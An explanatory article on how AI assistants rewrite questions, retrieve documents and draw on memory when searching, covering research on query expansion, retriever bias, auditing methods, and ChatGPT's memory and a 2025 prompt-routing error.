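# How Retrieval and Query Rewriting Change What a Language Model Reads, and Who Can See It

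## What a language model reads when it searches

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes an answer using its training and its context. Training, which ended some months before the conversation, set the model's billions of numerical weights. The context is everything the model receives as input when it writes, and the user's question is only one part of it. The context starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or developer that the user usually does not see. It also includes the conversation so far and, in many products, memory, meaning stored facts about the user or summaries of past chats that the software adds to later contexts. When the assistant searches the web, the context also includes text that strangers wrote.

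Retrieval means finding documents or passages outside the model that may help with an answer. Often the model or other software first rewords the user's request to suit a search system, which engineers call query rewriting. These two steps determine much of what the model reads when it searches, and the user may see little of either.

The text a language model retrieves can largely determine its answer to a factual question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system that looked up Wikipedia passages before answering. They tested it with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2016 and, without retraining the model, with one from December 2018. They asked about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates, with questions such as who is the President of Peru. The system got 70% of the 2016 leaders right with the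 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders right with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, the scores were 12% and 4%.

Providers add these steps for two reasons. First, a model's weights do not update themselves, so it has no access to this morning's news or last week's prices unless they are in its context. Second, what people type to an assistant is often a poor search query. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval methods, traces irrelevant results, and then worse answers, to queries that are badly phrased, too vague or ambiguous. For example, someone who has followed the conversation will understand "what about the cheaper one?", but a search engine usually receives little besides the query, so it can't tell what "one" refers to.

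### One search, in order

In an invented example, a woman spends ten minutes asking an assistant how heat pumps work, then types "ok and is there still money for that?" The product's memory contains a line from last year, "lives in Leeds, owns a terraced house". She moved to Glasgow in the spring but has never mentioned it to the assistant.

The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, lists what triggers a search in Claude (recent events, current prices, facts about organisations or products that might have changed) and what does not (mathematics, brainstorming, greetings). Developers can raise or lower the threshold through the system prompt. There is no common standard across companies. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four companies' models and got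 very different decisions about whether to search. In the heat-pump case, the word "still" suggests that something may have changed, so the model searches.

The model then writes a search query. It takes "heat pump" from the conversation to specify what the money is for. For the location, it takes Leeds from memory and widens it to England. The date comes from the system prompt. The resulting query is "heat pump grant England terraced house December 2026", and none of those words are in her message. Another product might have used query fan-out, splitting the question into several sub-queries that run in parallel, such as one about amounts and one about deadlines.

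The search engine returns a list of pages, with titles, addresses and some of their text. One page mentions a scheme, here called the Warm Terrace Grant, that left no trace in the model's weights. The model could only have got the name from these results. It then searches for "Warm Terrace Grant closing date" and opens the official page. This is called agentic search, in which a model decides whether to search, writes the queries, reads the results and may search again. Its later queries draw on its earlier results. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, 2026) examined 14.44 million search requests that outside agents had sent to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service. On average, 54% of the terms that were new in a query already appeared in the results the agent had received. The measure matches words, so it cannot prove that the agents took the terms from those results, and a model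 could have produced some of them unaided.

By this point the search may have returned twenty pages, mostly menus, advertising and paragraphs about something else. Many systems have a second model rerank the results and keep the top few. Claude can write a small program that picks out the relevant parts before anything reaches the context. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are deliberately hard to find online. Across two benchmarks and two models, it also cut the amount of input by 24%. But a filter can also remove a sentence because a few lines of code, written for this one question, failed to match it. In the invented case, the filter keeps three passages about the grant but drops a line at the foot of one page, which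 notes that Scotland has its own scheme.

The software then combines the system prompt, the memory, the conversation and the three passages into one long text, and the model writes: "Yes. Owners of terraced houses can claim up to £6,000 towards a heat pump if they apply by 31 March." It adds a link to the official page. That page contains this information, so the sentence is a supported claim, meaning that the text of the given source entails it. However, she can't claim the money because she lives in Glasgow.

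### The same search in symbols

A compact notation makes it easier to point at the place where something went wrong.

```
q₁ = R(u, h, m, s)
D₁ = S(q₁)
q₂ = R(u, h, m, s, D₁)
C  = A(s, h, m, F(D))
y  ~ p(y | C)
```

Here u is the user's latest message, h the history of the conversation, m the memory and s the system prompt with its instructions. R does the rewriting and produces the first query, q₁. S is the search system and D₁ the set of documents it returns. Later queries also take the earlier documents as input, as in the third line, and D without a number stands for the documents from all the rounds together. F is the filter, which covers ranking, selection and compression. A assembles the instructions, the history (which by now includes the latest message), the memory and the filtered documents into one text, the context C. In the last line, the product draws an answer y from p(y |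 C), the probabilities that the model's weights assign to possible answers given that context. Because the answer is drawn at random, the same question can get different answers.

In the heat-pump case, the problem started in m and passed through q₁ into D₁. F then removed the one line that might have exposed it. Nothing went wrong in p, and a much better model given the same C would probably have written the same sentence.

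Real software is less tidy than the letters. In agentic search there is usually no separate R, because the same model writes the queries and the answer, and each query is itself a draw from a context. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the context at step t as everything the agent has observed and done so far:

```
cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
```

Each o is an observation, such as a page of results, and each a is an action, such as a search. The next action depends on the whole sequence, so a misleading page in round one can change what the model searches for in round two, before anyone weighs that page as evidence. The filter may also run after every round, and then anything it drops cannot prompt a later query.

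### From a single lookup to trained searchers

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system retrieves text, places it in the model's context and has the model answer from it. Their system converted the question, as written, to a list of numbers and looked for the closest matches among 21 million hundred-word passages of Wikipedia. It searched once and did not rewrite the question. A year later, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to do the searching itself in a text-only browser, using a short list of commands such as sending a query to Bing, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. The model then wrote its answer from only the question and the passages it had quoted. Yao and colleagues later produced a similar loop without extra training, by giving a model a handful of written examples in which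 thoughts, actions and results alternate. The loop was fragile. In a sample of its failures on questions that need several facts, they attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model found it hard to recover.

The next step was to train models to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model writes a query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer or uses up its turns. Training adjusts how likely the model is to produce the words it wrote, and skips the pasted results. On seven sets of questions, two small Qwen models trained this way did 41% and 20% better than RAG baselines.

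Search-R1 rewards the model based only on whether its final answer matches the reference answer. A query in odd shorthand that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as one the user would recognise, so training doesn't push the model to stay near the user's wording or to search in a way a person could follow.

### Four complaints that sound alike

People who object that AI search is opaque may mean any of four problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

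Sometimes a step is not shown. Google's guide for developers prints a sample response to a question about the Euro 2024 football final. The sample includes the query and the links under the answer, but not the text that the model read. Where one would expect the search results, there is only the code for a box of search suggestions. System prompts are only partly public. Anthropic publishes the ones for its apps, but for current models, the version in its *System prompts* is one that the apps use in some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in April 2026 that the published text also omits the descriptions of tools that the model receives, which Willison considers arguably the more important document for anyone who wants to get the most out of the product.

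Other steps are recorded but hard to find. OpenAI gives developers a list of citations, which includes only the most relevant references. Developers can also ask in their request for a list of sources, which includes every address the model consulted and is often longer. The logs that Amani and colleagues studied contained the queries and results behind people's answers, but users had donated those logs for research, which doesn't mean they could see the same information in the chat window.

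A third complaint is that users have too little control. Suppose the woman sees "heat pump grant England" on her screen while the assistant works. She may have no way to edit the query. She can still correct the mistake by writing "I live in Glasgow now" and asking again, but only if she noticed it. Earlier research allowed more direct correction. Lewis and colleagues described a library of passages that people could read and rewrite, and Yao and colleagues let a person steer the agent by editing its written thoughts. Rathee and colleagues describe a still older method, relevance feedback, in which users marked documents as relevant or not and the search system adjusted the query accordingly. In today's RAG systems, that feedback comes from models and rankers instead of users. An inspectable context is one that a user, developer or auditor can read in full and, in stronger versions, edit.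 It would restore some of this control.

The hardest complaint to settle is that the sources a product shows are not what influenced its answer. A citation is faithful only if the source influenced the claim, and a source can agree with a claim without having influenced it. Rathee and colleagues list among the standard failures of RAG the case where the system finds the right documents but the model answers from its training anyway. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of the documents it retrieved contained the answer. A link at the end of a sentence also can't show how much a source's influence varies from word to word. When Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz clues about Hemingway and tracked how much each passage counted for each word, a passage counted heavily at the first word of a book title and much less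 after that, apparently because the model could finish the title from its weights.

An answer can also omit sources that influenced it. Amani and colleagues found claims in chatbots' answers that matched search results the answers never cited. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method, in which people judged answers together with their references, encouraged a model to pick references those people would find convincing. A provenance display, which shows users the sources or memories an answer drew on, addresses the complaint that users are shown nothing. Whether it also addresses selective citation depends on how the product decides what to list.

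### Who gets to look

Nakano and colleagues wrote that one advantage of WebGPT was that people could inspect its entire browsing process. The researchers could do this because they had built the browser. In a commercial product, the provider can inspect the entire process, and three other parties see varying amounts of it.

The user sees the answer, usually some links, and in some products the queries. The developer, who builds a product on the provider's model, sees more and can change more. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers restrict a search to certain websites or block others, and OpenAI also lets them set how much text from the results reaches the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, the record of a search includes the queries "usually (but not always)". With Claude, the developer gets the address, title and age of each page, and up to 150 characters of any passage that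 the answer cites. The rest of the page text arrives encrypted, and the developer has to send it back unaltered for the conversation to continue. A developer who runs a private search engine over private documents can see everything in the notation except the inside of p.

Outside auditors, who may be researchers, journalists or regulators, have no fixed level of access. They can open an account and record what appears on the screen. They can pay for developer access, but then they are not testing the app itself, and Anthropic notes that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to developer access. They can also ask users for their logs, as Amani and colleagues did, but those logs lacked the ranking methods and the inner workings of the retrieval, which made it hard to tell the model's own behaviour from that of the software around it. An auditor would want a complete search record,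 meaning a log of one answer's searches that includes the queries, the results returned, the pages opened and the text passed to the model.

Even that might not be enough for the woman in Glasgow. An auditor with the full record of her search would find a sensible query, an official page and an answer that the page supports. The mistake is in a line of memory, and the auditor would have to know where she lives to notice it. If the auditor typed her messages into a fresh account instead, the context would not mention Leeds, the query would be different, and the mistake would not appear.

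## How rewriting a question changes the documents found

In the Glasgow case, an outdated fact in memory made the search go wrong. But rewriting can change the documents a model reads even when every stored fact is correct, because search results depend on how a query is phrased as well as its subject. The person who asked may never see the rewritten query. Even someone who does see it can't compare its results with those the original would have found.

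### Four ways to rewrite a question

The simplest method is paraphrase. Software asks a language model to reword the question for search, then sends the new version to the search system instead of the original. In an example from *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), "When was The Private Life of Helen of Troy published?" becomes "What is the publication date of The Private Life of Helen of Troy?"

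Another method keeps the question and adds terms to it. For example, adding "myocardial infarction" to a question about heart attacks helps if the best page uses only the medical name. GenQR asks a model five times for useful search terms and appends them to the question. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compares GenQR with nine other methods.

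A system can also split the question into sub-questions, as Google does in query fan-out. In QA-Expand, another method in the comparison by Bigdeli and colleagues, a model writes three sub-questions but answers them without searching. The model then filters and rewrites its answers, and the software attaches the remaining ones to the original question to make one long query.

*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fourth method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings). A model first writes a short passage that answers the question, in the style of a reference work. The software then looks for real documents that resemble this passage. The idea is that a real answer looks more like an invented answer than like a question. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the invented passage may contain false details, but expected the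 search step to keep its general subject and lose most of the errors. Query2Doc, a similar method, adds the invented passage to the question instead of replacing the question.

### How a guess can change the evidence

HyDE measures resemblance with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the examples here use two, so that each embedding can be drawn as an arrow on paper. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, it equals the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The arrows below have length 1, apart from rounding.

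```
question             q = (1, 0)
hypothetical answer  g = (0.6, 0.8)
document A           A = (0.9, 0.44)
document B           B = (0.5, 0.87)

q·A = 1 × 0.9   + 0 × 0.44   = 0.90
q·B = 1 × 0.5   + 0 × 0.87   = 0.50
g·A = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.89
g·B = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.87 = 1.00
```

Searching with the question ranks A first, but searching the same documents with the hypothetical answer ranks B first. If the software passes only the top result to the model, the model's guess has changed the evidence it reads, and the user sees neither the guess nor A.

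This may be an improvement, since A may only repeat the words of the question while B answers it. But B may also have come first because the guess was wrong. When Goyal and colleagues used HyDE on "Where was Cesare Mori born?", the model wrote a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia. Mori was an Italian official who fought the Sicilian Mafia in the 1920s, and Borgia had died four centuries earlier.

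Gao and colleagues also describe a version that averages the embedding of the question with the embeddings of one or more guesses. In the example, averaging the question with one guess gives (0.8, 0.4), and A again scores higher than B, by 0.90 to 0.75. With four identical guesses, the average is (0.68, 0.64), and B again scores higher, by 0.897 to 0.894. An engineer chooses the number of guesses, and in this example that choice determines which document the model reads.

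### When the model does not know the answer

In an early test on a set of web searches from 2019, Gao and colleagues found that HyDE raised the score of a retriever called Contriever from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100, without further training of Contriever or the language model. The score was nDCG@10, a common measure of search quality that rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

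Some of that gain may come from what the model learned in training. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested HyDE and Query2Doc on fact-checking, where the system has to find evidence for or against a claim. They checked whether each invented passage already contained a sentence that the real evidence entailed. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, 83.5% of the HyDE passages written by GPT-4o-mini contained such a sentence. For the claims with those passages, the system found 40% of the evidence in its first five results. For the other claims it found 23.4%, less than the 26.8% Contriever averaged across all claims when it searched without invented passages. Claims the model learned nothing about may be harder to search for with any method, so the comparison does not prove that the invented passages caused the lower result.

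*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by measuring the effect of rewriting separately for questions the model could and could not answer unaided. On real Google questions, with Contriever as the retriever, Query2Doc raised nDCG@10 by 2.5 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 2.3 points when it did not. A method that only paraphrased the question helped slightly in both cases, probably because paraphrasing requires less knowledge of the subject.

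In tests on the most ambiguous web searches, adding keywords improved the first ten results by about 11 points but cut the share of relevant documents in the first hundred by about 17 points. The added words helped to find documents about the popular meaning of a query but pushed out documents about less common meanings, so someone who meant one of those might find nothing about it.

Abe and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and current models have far more knowledge stored in their weights. But the weights still lack some facts, such as the Warm Terrace Grant in the heat-pump search. A hypothetical answer there would probably have described an older scheme and led the search towards pages about it.

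### Does rewriting correct a biased retriever?

Goyal and colleagues studied a different problem. Dense retrievers, which rank documents by comparing embeddings, often give high scores to documents for reasons unrelated to the answer. They tested whether rewriting reduces this, using pairs of documents that Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built for *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* from Wikipedia articles. Each pair isolates one of four biases:

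- For brevity, the question is which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. One document is a single sentence identifying it as an episode of *The Simpsons*. The other has the same sentence followed by the broadcast date and the plot.
- For position, the two documents contain the same sentences, but the answer comes first in one and last in the other.
- For literal matching, the question asks when "Seyhun" was born. One document spells the name that way and the other has "Houshang Seyhoun".
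- For repetition, both documents say where James Paul Maher was born, but one mentions his name more often.

Both documents in each of these pairs contain the answer, so a retriever without the bias would not consistently rank either one higher. Goyal and colleagues ran 200 pairs for each bias through six retrievers, first with the original questions and then with five kinds of rewriting: paraphrase, HyDE, Query2Doc, and versions of HyDE and Query2Doc in which the model first trained on the article behind the pair. They did not test added terms or sub-questions. The main results come from rewrites by Google's Gemma 3, and a smaller Qwen model gave similar results.

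They measured bias with a t-statistic:

```
t = d / (s / √n)
```

Here d is the average gap between the scores of the two documents, s is how much that gap varies from pair to pair, and n is the number of pairs. A t far from zero means that the retriever consistently favors the same kind of document. The average size of t across the six retrievers and four biases fell 54%, from 8.72 with the original questions to 4.02 with paraphrases. Of the 24 combinations of retriever and bias, 21 showed a statistically significant bias with the original questions, and 13 still did with paraphrases.

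The 54% is the fall in t after paraphrase, not the share of wrong documents removed, since neither document in these pairs is wrong. t can fall because the average gap d shrinks or because the gap varies more, which makes s larger. If s doubles while d stays the same, t halves, although the retriever still favours short documents by as much on average.

A harder test combined the biases by pairing two documents. One is short and repeats the name in the question but lacks the answer. The other has the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeats the title and adds that the game got mixed reviews. The second names the publisher, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Fayyaz and colleagues found that each of the eight retrievers they tested chose the document with the answer less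 than 10% of the time.

Goyal and colleagues reported this test for three retrievers. CoCo-DR responded most to rewriting:

| Query | Fall in average t, six retrievers | Right document chosen when biases combine, CoCo-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | – | 2.0% |
| Paraphrase | 54% | 3.6% |
| Query2Doc | 30% | 18.0% |
| HyDE | 20% | 20.0% |
| HyDE after training on the source article | 22% | 26.0% |

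Paraphrase looked best on the single-bias tests but did almost nothing on the combined test. It made no difference there with the other two retrievers, and HyDE got them only to 2.8% and 4.0%. The results also conflict for CoCo-DR. HyDE raised its average t on the single-bias tests from 4.09 to 7.66, which made it seem much more biased, yet on the combined test CoCo-DR gained more from HyDE than any other retriever did.

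To find out why, Goyal and colleagues measured how closely each retriever's scores followed features such as document length and the position of the answer. After paraphrase, the scores followed the answer's position several times more closely, and repetition more than twice as closely, even though t had fallen for both biases. They concluded that paraphrase had mainly made the scores noisier, which hides a bias without removing it. With HyDE and Query2Doc, by contrast, the link between score and length weakened by about half, and the link with literal matching also weakened. They call this genuine decorrelation, meaning that the scores depended less on those features.

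The evidence for the second mechanism is mixed. Every method, including HyDE, strengthened the link with repetition, perhaps because models repeat the words of a question when they answer it. HyDE and Query2Doc weakened the link with position only when the model had already trained on the article that contained the answer, and a system that already had that article would not need to search for it. The noise explanation is inferred from a falling t and a rising correlation. It fits the failure of paraphrase on the combined test, but a direct comparison of d and s before and after rewriting would have been stronger evidence.

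### The same rewrite, different search systems

All six retrievers in that experiment compare embeddings, but Bigdeli and colleagues ran their ten methods on three kinds of search system. BM25, a standard method that predates language models, matches words and gives rare ones more weight. SPLADE also matches terms, but first uses a neural network to add related ones. BGE compares embeddings. The researchers used four language models and nine test sets, and kept most other settings fixed because each earlier paper had tested its own method under different conditions.

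The table gives nDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for 43 web searches from 2019, with GPT-4.1 doing the rewriting.

| Query | BM25 | SPLADE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.506 | 0.731 | 0.702 |
| Added terms (GenQR) | 0.548 | 0.707 | 0.702 |
| Sub-questions with answers (QA-Expand) | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.737 |
| Question plus invented passage (Query2Doc) | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.728 |

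An invented passage helps BM25 a great deal because it supplies words that the right page contains but the question lacked. SPLADE already adds such words, so adding more helps little and can make the results worse. BGE improves slightly with some rewriting methods and not at all with others.

BM25 with an invented passage performs nearly as well as BGE with the plain question and costs much less to run, which gives companies a reason to keep rewriting questions. Jedidi and Lin (2026) narrowed the gap further in *Revisiting BM25 Feedback Models using HyDE* by adding older techniques for adjusting queries.

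The gains also vary by subject. On questions about finance, the best method raised BM25's score only from 0.236 to 0.269. A method that does well with one language model may also do less well with another. When Bigdeli and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, the new ranking of the ten methods had no statistically significant correlation with the old one. A company that moves its rewriting to a cheaper model may therefore need to choose its method again.

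Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, studied which kind of query each retriever handles best. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to rewrite questions, basing the reward on how high the right document ranked in the results. For Contriever, the models mostly learned to write long descriptive passages. For BM25 they learned to write keywords, and for Qwen3-Embedding, another embedding system, they learned to write something closer to a question. The rewrites for different retrievers were close in meaning but very different in form, and a style that suited one retriever generally did not suit another.

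Small changes in a query's wording sometimes had a large effect on its score. For a question about whether it is possible to be white and Latino, the rewrite "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542 with Contriever, while "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965. Few people would guess this difference from reading the two queries. Across 14 test sets, rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a capable general model, lowered Contriever's average from 28.8 to 27.0 out of 100, and to 27.4 when the model's instructions explained what suits Contriever. The trained rewriter raised the average to 35.0.

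### The user's own wording

Users control how they word a question, and the wording can change whether a system searches and whether it answers correctly. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people reword 600 test questions, producing two versions of each with the same meaning. They gave these versions to systems in which the model decides whether to search. With one Qwen model, at least one of the two rewordings reversed that decision in up to 55% of cases. On questions that need several facts, a system built on a 32-billion-parameter model answered 59.2% correctly with the original wording and 43.4% with people's rewordings.

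One example shows how a small difference in wording can have a growing effect during agentic search. The question was whether the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* was born first. The reworded version was clumsier and had a typing error. Its first two searches were almost the same as those for the original question, but the third began to diverge. By the fourth, the model was searching for "harvest 3000 years korean movie director", although the film is Ethiopian. Neither of the last two searches found any of the documents needed for the answer.

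Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which short, unusual wording makes searches drift and miss documents, which leads to wrong answers. Several of these links rest on weak correlations, such as 0.29 between the length of the reworded question and how closely the later searches followed the original ones. The participants also reworded existing test questions, which is not quite the same as asking their own. But the drop in accuracy is large, and a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether a different wording would have led to better documents.

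### Comparing results with and without rewriting

In many cases, search assistants would give worse answers if they stopped rewriting and used the words people type. On the 2019 web searches, going from Query2Doc back to the original question would lower BM25's score by about a quarter. A provider could show users the rewritten query, which would expose a blunder like the Cesare Borgia one. But users still couldn't tell which documents the rewrite had pushed out, or whether those were better, because that depends on the retriever, the rewriting model and settings such as the number of guesses, which they can't see from the query.

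Liang, McDonald and Ounis (2026), in *Explaining When PRF Fails*, propose participatory auditing, in which ordinary people compare the documents found with and without a change to the query. They tested it on pseudo-relevance feedback (PRF), an older form of query expansion that does not require a language model to write anything. The software searches once, treats the top results as relevant, adds terms from them to the query and searches again. This automates the relevance feedback that users once gave by hand.

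Their audit used the same 43 web searches as the table above. For each one, they took equal numbers of documents from the searches with and without expansion, mixed them and showed them in a three-by-three grid. Participants opened the documents that looked useful and selected the passages that seemed relevant. They did not know which search had supplied each document, so they could not deliberately favour one system.

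The 108 participants were in two separate groups of 54. With the first group, expansion helped on 9 of the 43 queries, harmed 11 and made no clear difference on 23. An average over all the queries would have hidden these differences. With the second group, the software used expansion selectively. For this kind of expansion at least, turning it off for the harmed queries raised users' engagement with the results more (by 68.5%) than using it only for the queries it helped (37.0%).

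Recruiting people for every new query would be impractical, so Liang and colleagues propose that a language model take over ranking the mixed documents after the audit. The software would use expansion if the documents from the expanded search ranked higher. The interface could then show users the passages behind that decision. In the vector example, they would see A and B side by side and could tell what the guess had displaced.

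Nobody has yet shown that the same audit works for HyDE or for a chatbot that searches several times. The participants also judged queries from a test collection, and people can usually judge relevance better for questions they asked themselves. The audit also needs the search results both with and without rewriting. A provider can switch the rewriting off to get the second set, but an outside researcher who types a question into a commercial assistant gets only one.

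## ChatGPT: search queries built from memory and rewritten prompts

Two people who type the same question into ChatGPT may get different search results. One reason is that ChatGPT can add facts the user did not type, such as a city or a diet, to a search query. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives several examples in its help pages.

### From a question to a query

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside search providers, and typically rewrites the user's question into one or more queries for them. In one example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". CHS-114 is an experimental drug that the researcher never mentioned, so the name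 presumably came from the first results or from the model's training.

Two other examples add personal information:

| What the user asks | What ChatGPT adds | Possible query |
|---|---|---|
| "What are some good restaurants near me?" | An approximate location, estimated from the internet connection | "top restaurants San Francisco" |
| For nearby restaurants the user might like | Memories that the user is vegan and lives in San Francisco | "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" |

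In the first example, the search could hardly work without the city, because "near me" does not tell a search engine where the user is. ChatGPT estimates the city from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. In the second example, "vegan" probably improves the results, but it may also exclude restaurants that serve good vegan food without advertising it. If this user wants to take visiting parents to a steakhouse, the memory makes the results worse, and the user may not realise why.

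The city in the second example comes from memory, and it can conflict with the location estimated from the IP address when someone travels. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer elsewhere, can also make that estimate wrong. OpenAI warns that both a VPN and a saved location may affect results, but does not explain which location ChatGPT uses when the saved and estimated locations differ. It advises users who get results for the wrong area to include their city, neighbourhood or postal code in the question.

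OpenAI announced in its release notes of April 16, 2025 that ChatGPT could use memories in searches, as Goodwin reported in *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*. OpenAI's help page already included the vegan example then. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, still says that memory can personalise web searches. In both years OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "may" do this, so the examples show what ChatGPT can do but not how often it does it.

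ChatGPT's memory has expanded since 2025 and, depending on the user's plan and region, can now draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, as well as saved memories and past chats. In principle, a sentence in an old email could therefore affect a web search, although OpenAI's examples involve only saved memories.

### What outside search providers receive

A search provider receives the rewritten query and sometimes the user's general location. OpenAI says it does not send the IP address itself or any ChatGPT account information, so the provider has no name or account to attach to the query. The query can still contain personal information. "Good vegan restaurants San Francisco" reveals a diet and a city that many people share, but a query that combined a rare illness with a small town might describe only one person.

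Rewriting normally keeps the search provider from seeing the user's own words. But in November 2025, website owners found what looked like people's ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which Google searches led to their pages. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* describes an analysis by Jason Packer, owner of the consulting firm Quantable. Packer reasoned that ChatGPT had probably been running ordinary Google searches with the prompts, because searches through a private connection to Google would not have appeared in the tool. Any site Google considered relevant might then have received the text.

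OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it had fixed an error that temporarily affected how a small number of search queries were routed. According to TechSpot, OpenAI did not say how many, and BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places* adds that the company neither confirmed nor denied taking results from Google. These accounts all rely on Packer and Ars Technica, so they are not independent evidence. OpenAI's reply establishes that a routing error occurred, but Packer's explanation of it is plausible but unconfirmed, and the number of people affected is unknown.

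In an earlier privacy problem, private conversations appeared in Google's results after users clicked a button to share them. Packer pointed out that this time users hadn't clicked anything. For a while, website operators could read users' prompts without those users knowing that ChatGPT had sent the prompts anywhere.

### What ChatGPT remembers

What memory can add to a query depends on what the memory contains. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied those contents in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, using data that normally only OpenAI and its users have. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers used Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to find regular ChatGPT users who requested their data and donated it. The 80 participants each had at least 100 conversations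 and 90 days of active use. About 63% were from Europe and 34% from the United States.

When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", which leaves an entry in the conversation log. The researchers searched the logs for these entries and traced each one to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people.

They then searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. This method would miss requests phrased in other ways, and the listed search terms are all English, although some participants mainly used other languages. The true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher, but the search would have to have missed a great many requests to change the finding that ChatGPT created most memories unasked.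 OpenAI's policy also allows ChatGPT to save useful details without a request.

Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the memories and the legal definitions and had it classify the contents. It classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data, such as names or economic circumstances. It classified 52%, including some of the same memories, as describing the user's state of mind, most often something the user wanted. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions.

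About 7% of the memories contained what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Health was the most common, and 35% of the participants with memories had some health information stored. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o's labels for personal data agreed with those of human annotators only 73% of the time. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. The study did not examine web searches, so it does not show that ChatGPT put anyone's health information into a query.

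### How accurate are the memories?

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said, but they measured the share of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's earlier text, and 84% is the average. A memory can share most of its words with a message and still get the meaning wrong. For example, if someone writes "my sister is vegan and I eat everything", every word of the false memory "I eat vegan" matches.

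The result also depends on how much text each memory is compared with. With only the message that triggered the memory, the average was 47%. It rose to 63% with the user's earlier messages in the same conversation, to 70% with memories from that conversation, and to 84% with memories from past conversations. Some of this increase would happen by chance, because a longer text has more words to match. Since the comparison text included older memories, a new memory that repeated an old mistake would also score well.

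In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history, on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably right but which the user did not say. Some memories scored too low because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

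Neither test checks whether a memory is still true. If the woman in Glasgow had once written that she lived in Leeds, the memory "Lives in Leeds" would get full marks.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in June 2026, when it announced a new memory system in a post published in Bengali as *ChatGPT মেমোরির জন্য আরও শক্তিশালী ভিত্তি* ("A stronger foundation for ChatGPT memory"). In one of the post's examples, a user asks for takeaway places that are still open, and an older model suggests some in Singapore, although the user's trip there is over. The new system reviews past chats in the background, which OpenAI calls dreaming, and updates what it has stored. After the trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

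Software can work out from a trip's end date that the trip is over, but a home address has no such date. If the woman never mentions Glasgow, the new system has no information it could use to correct her home address from Leeds.

### Checking and correcting memory

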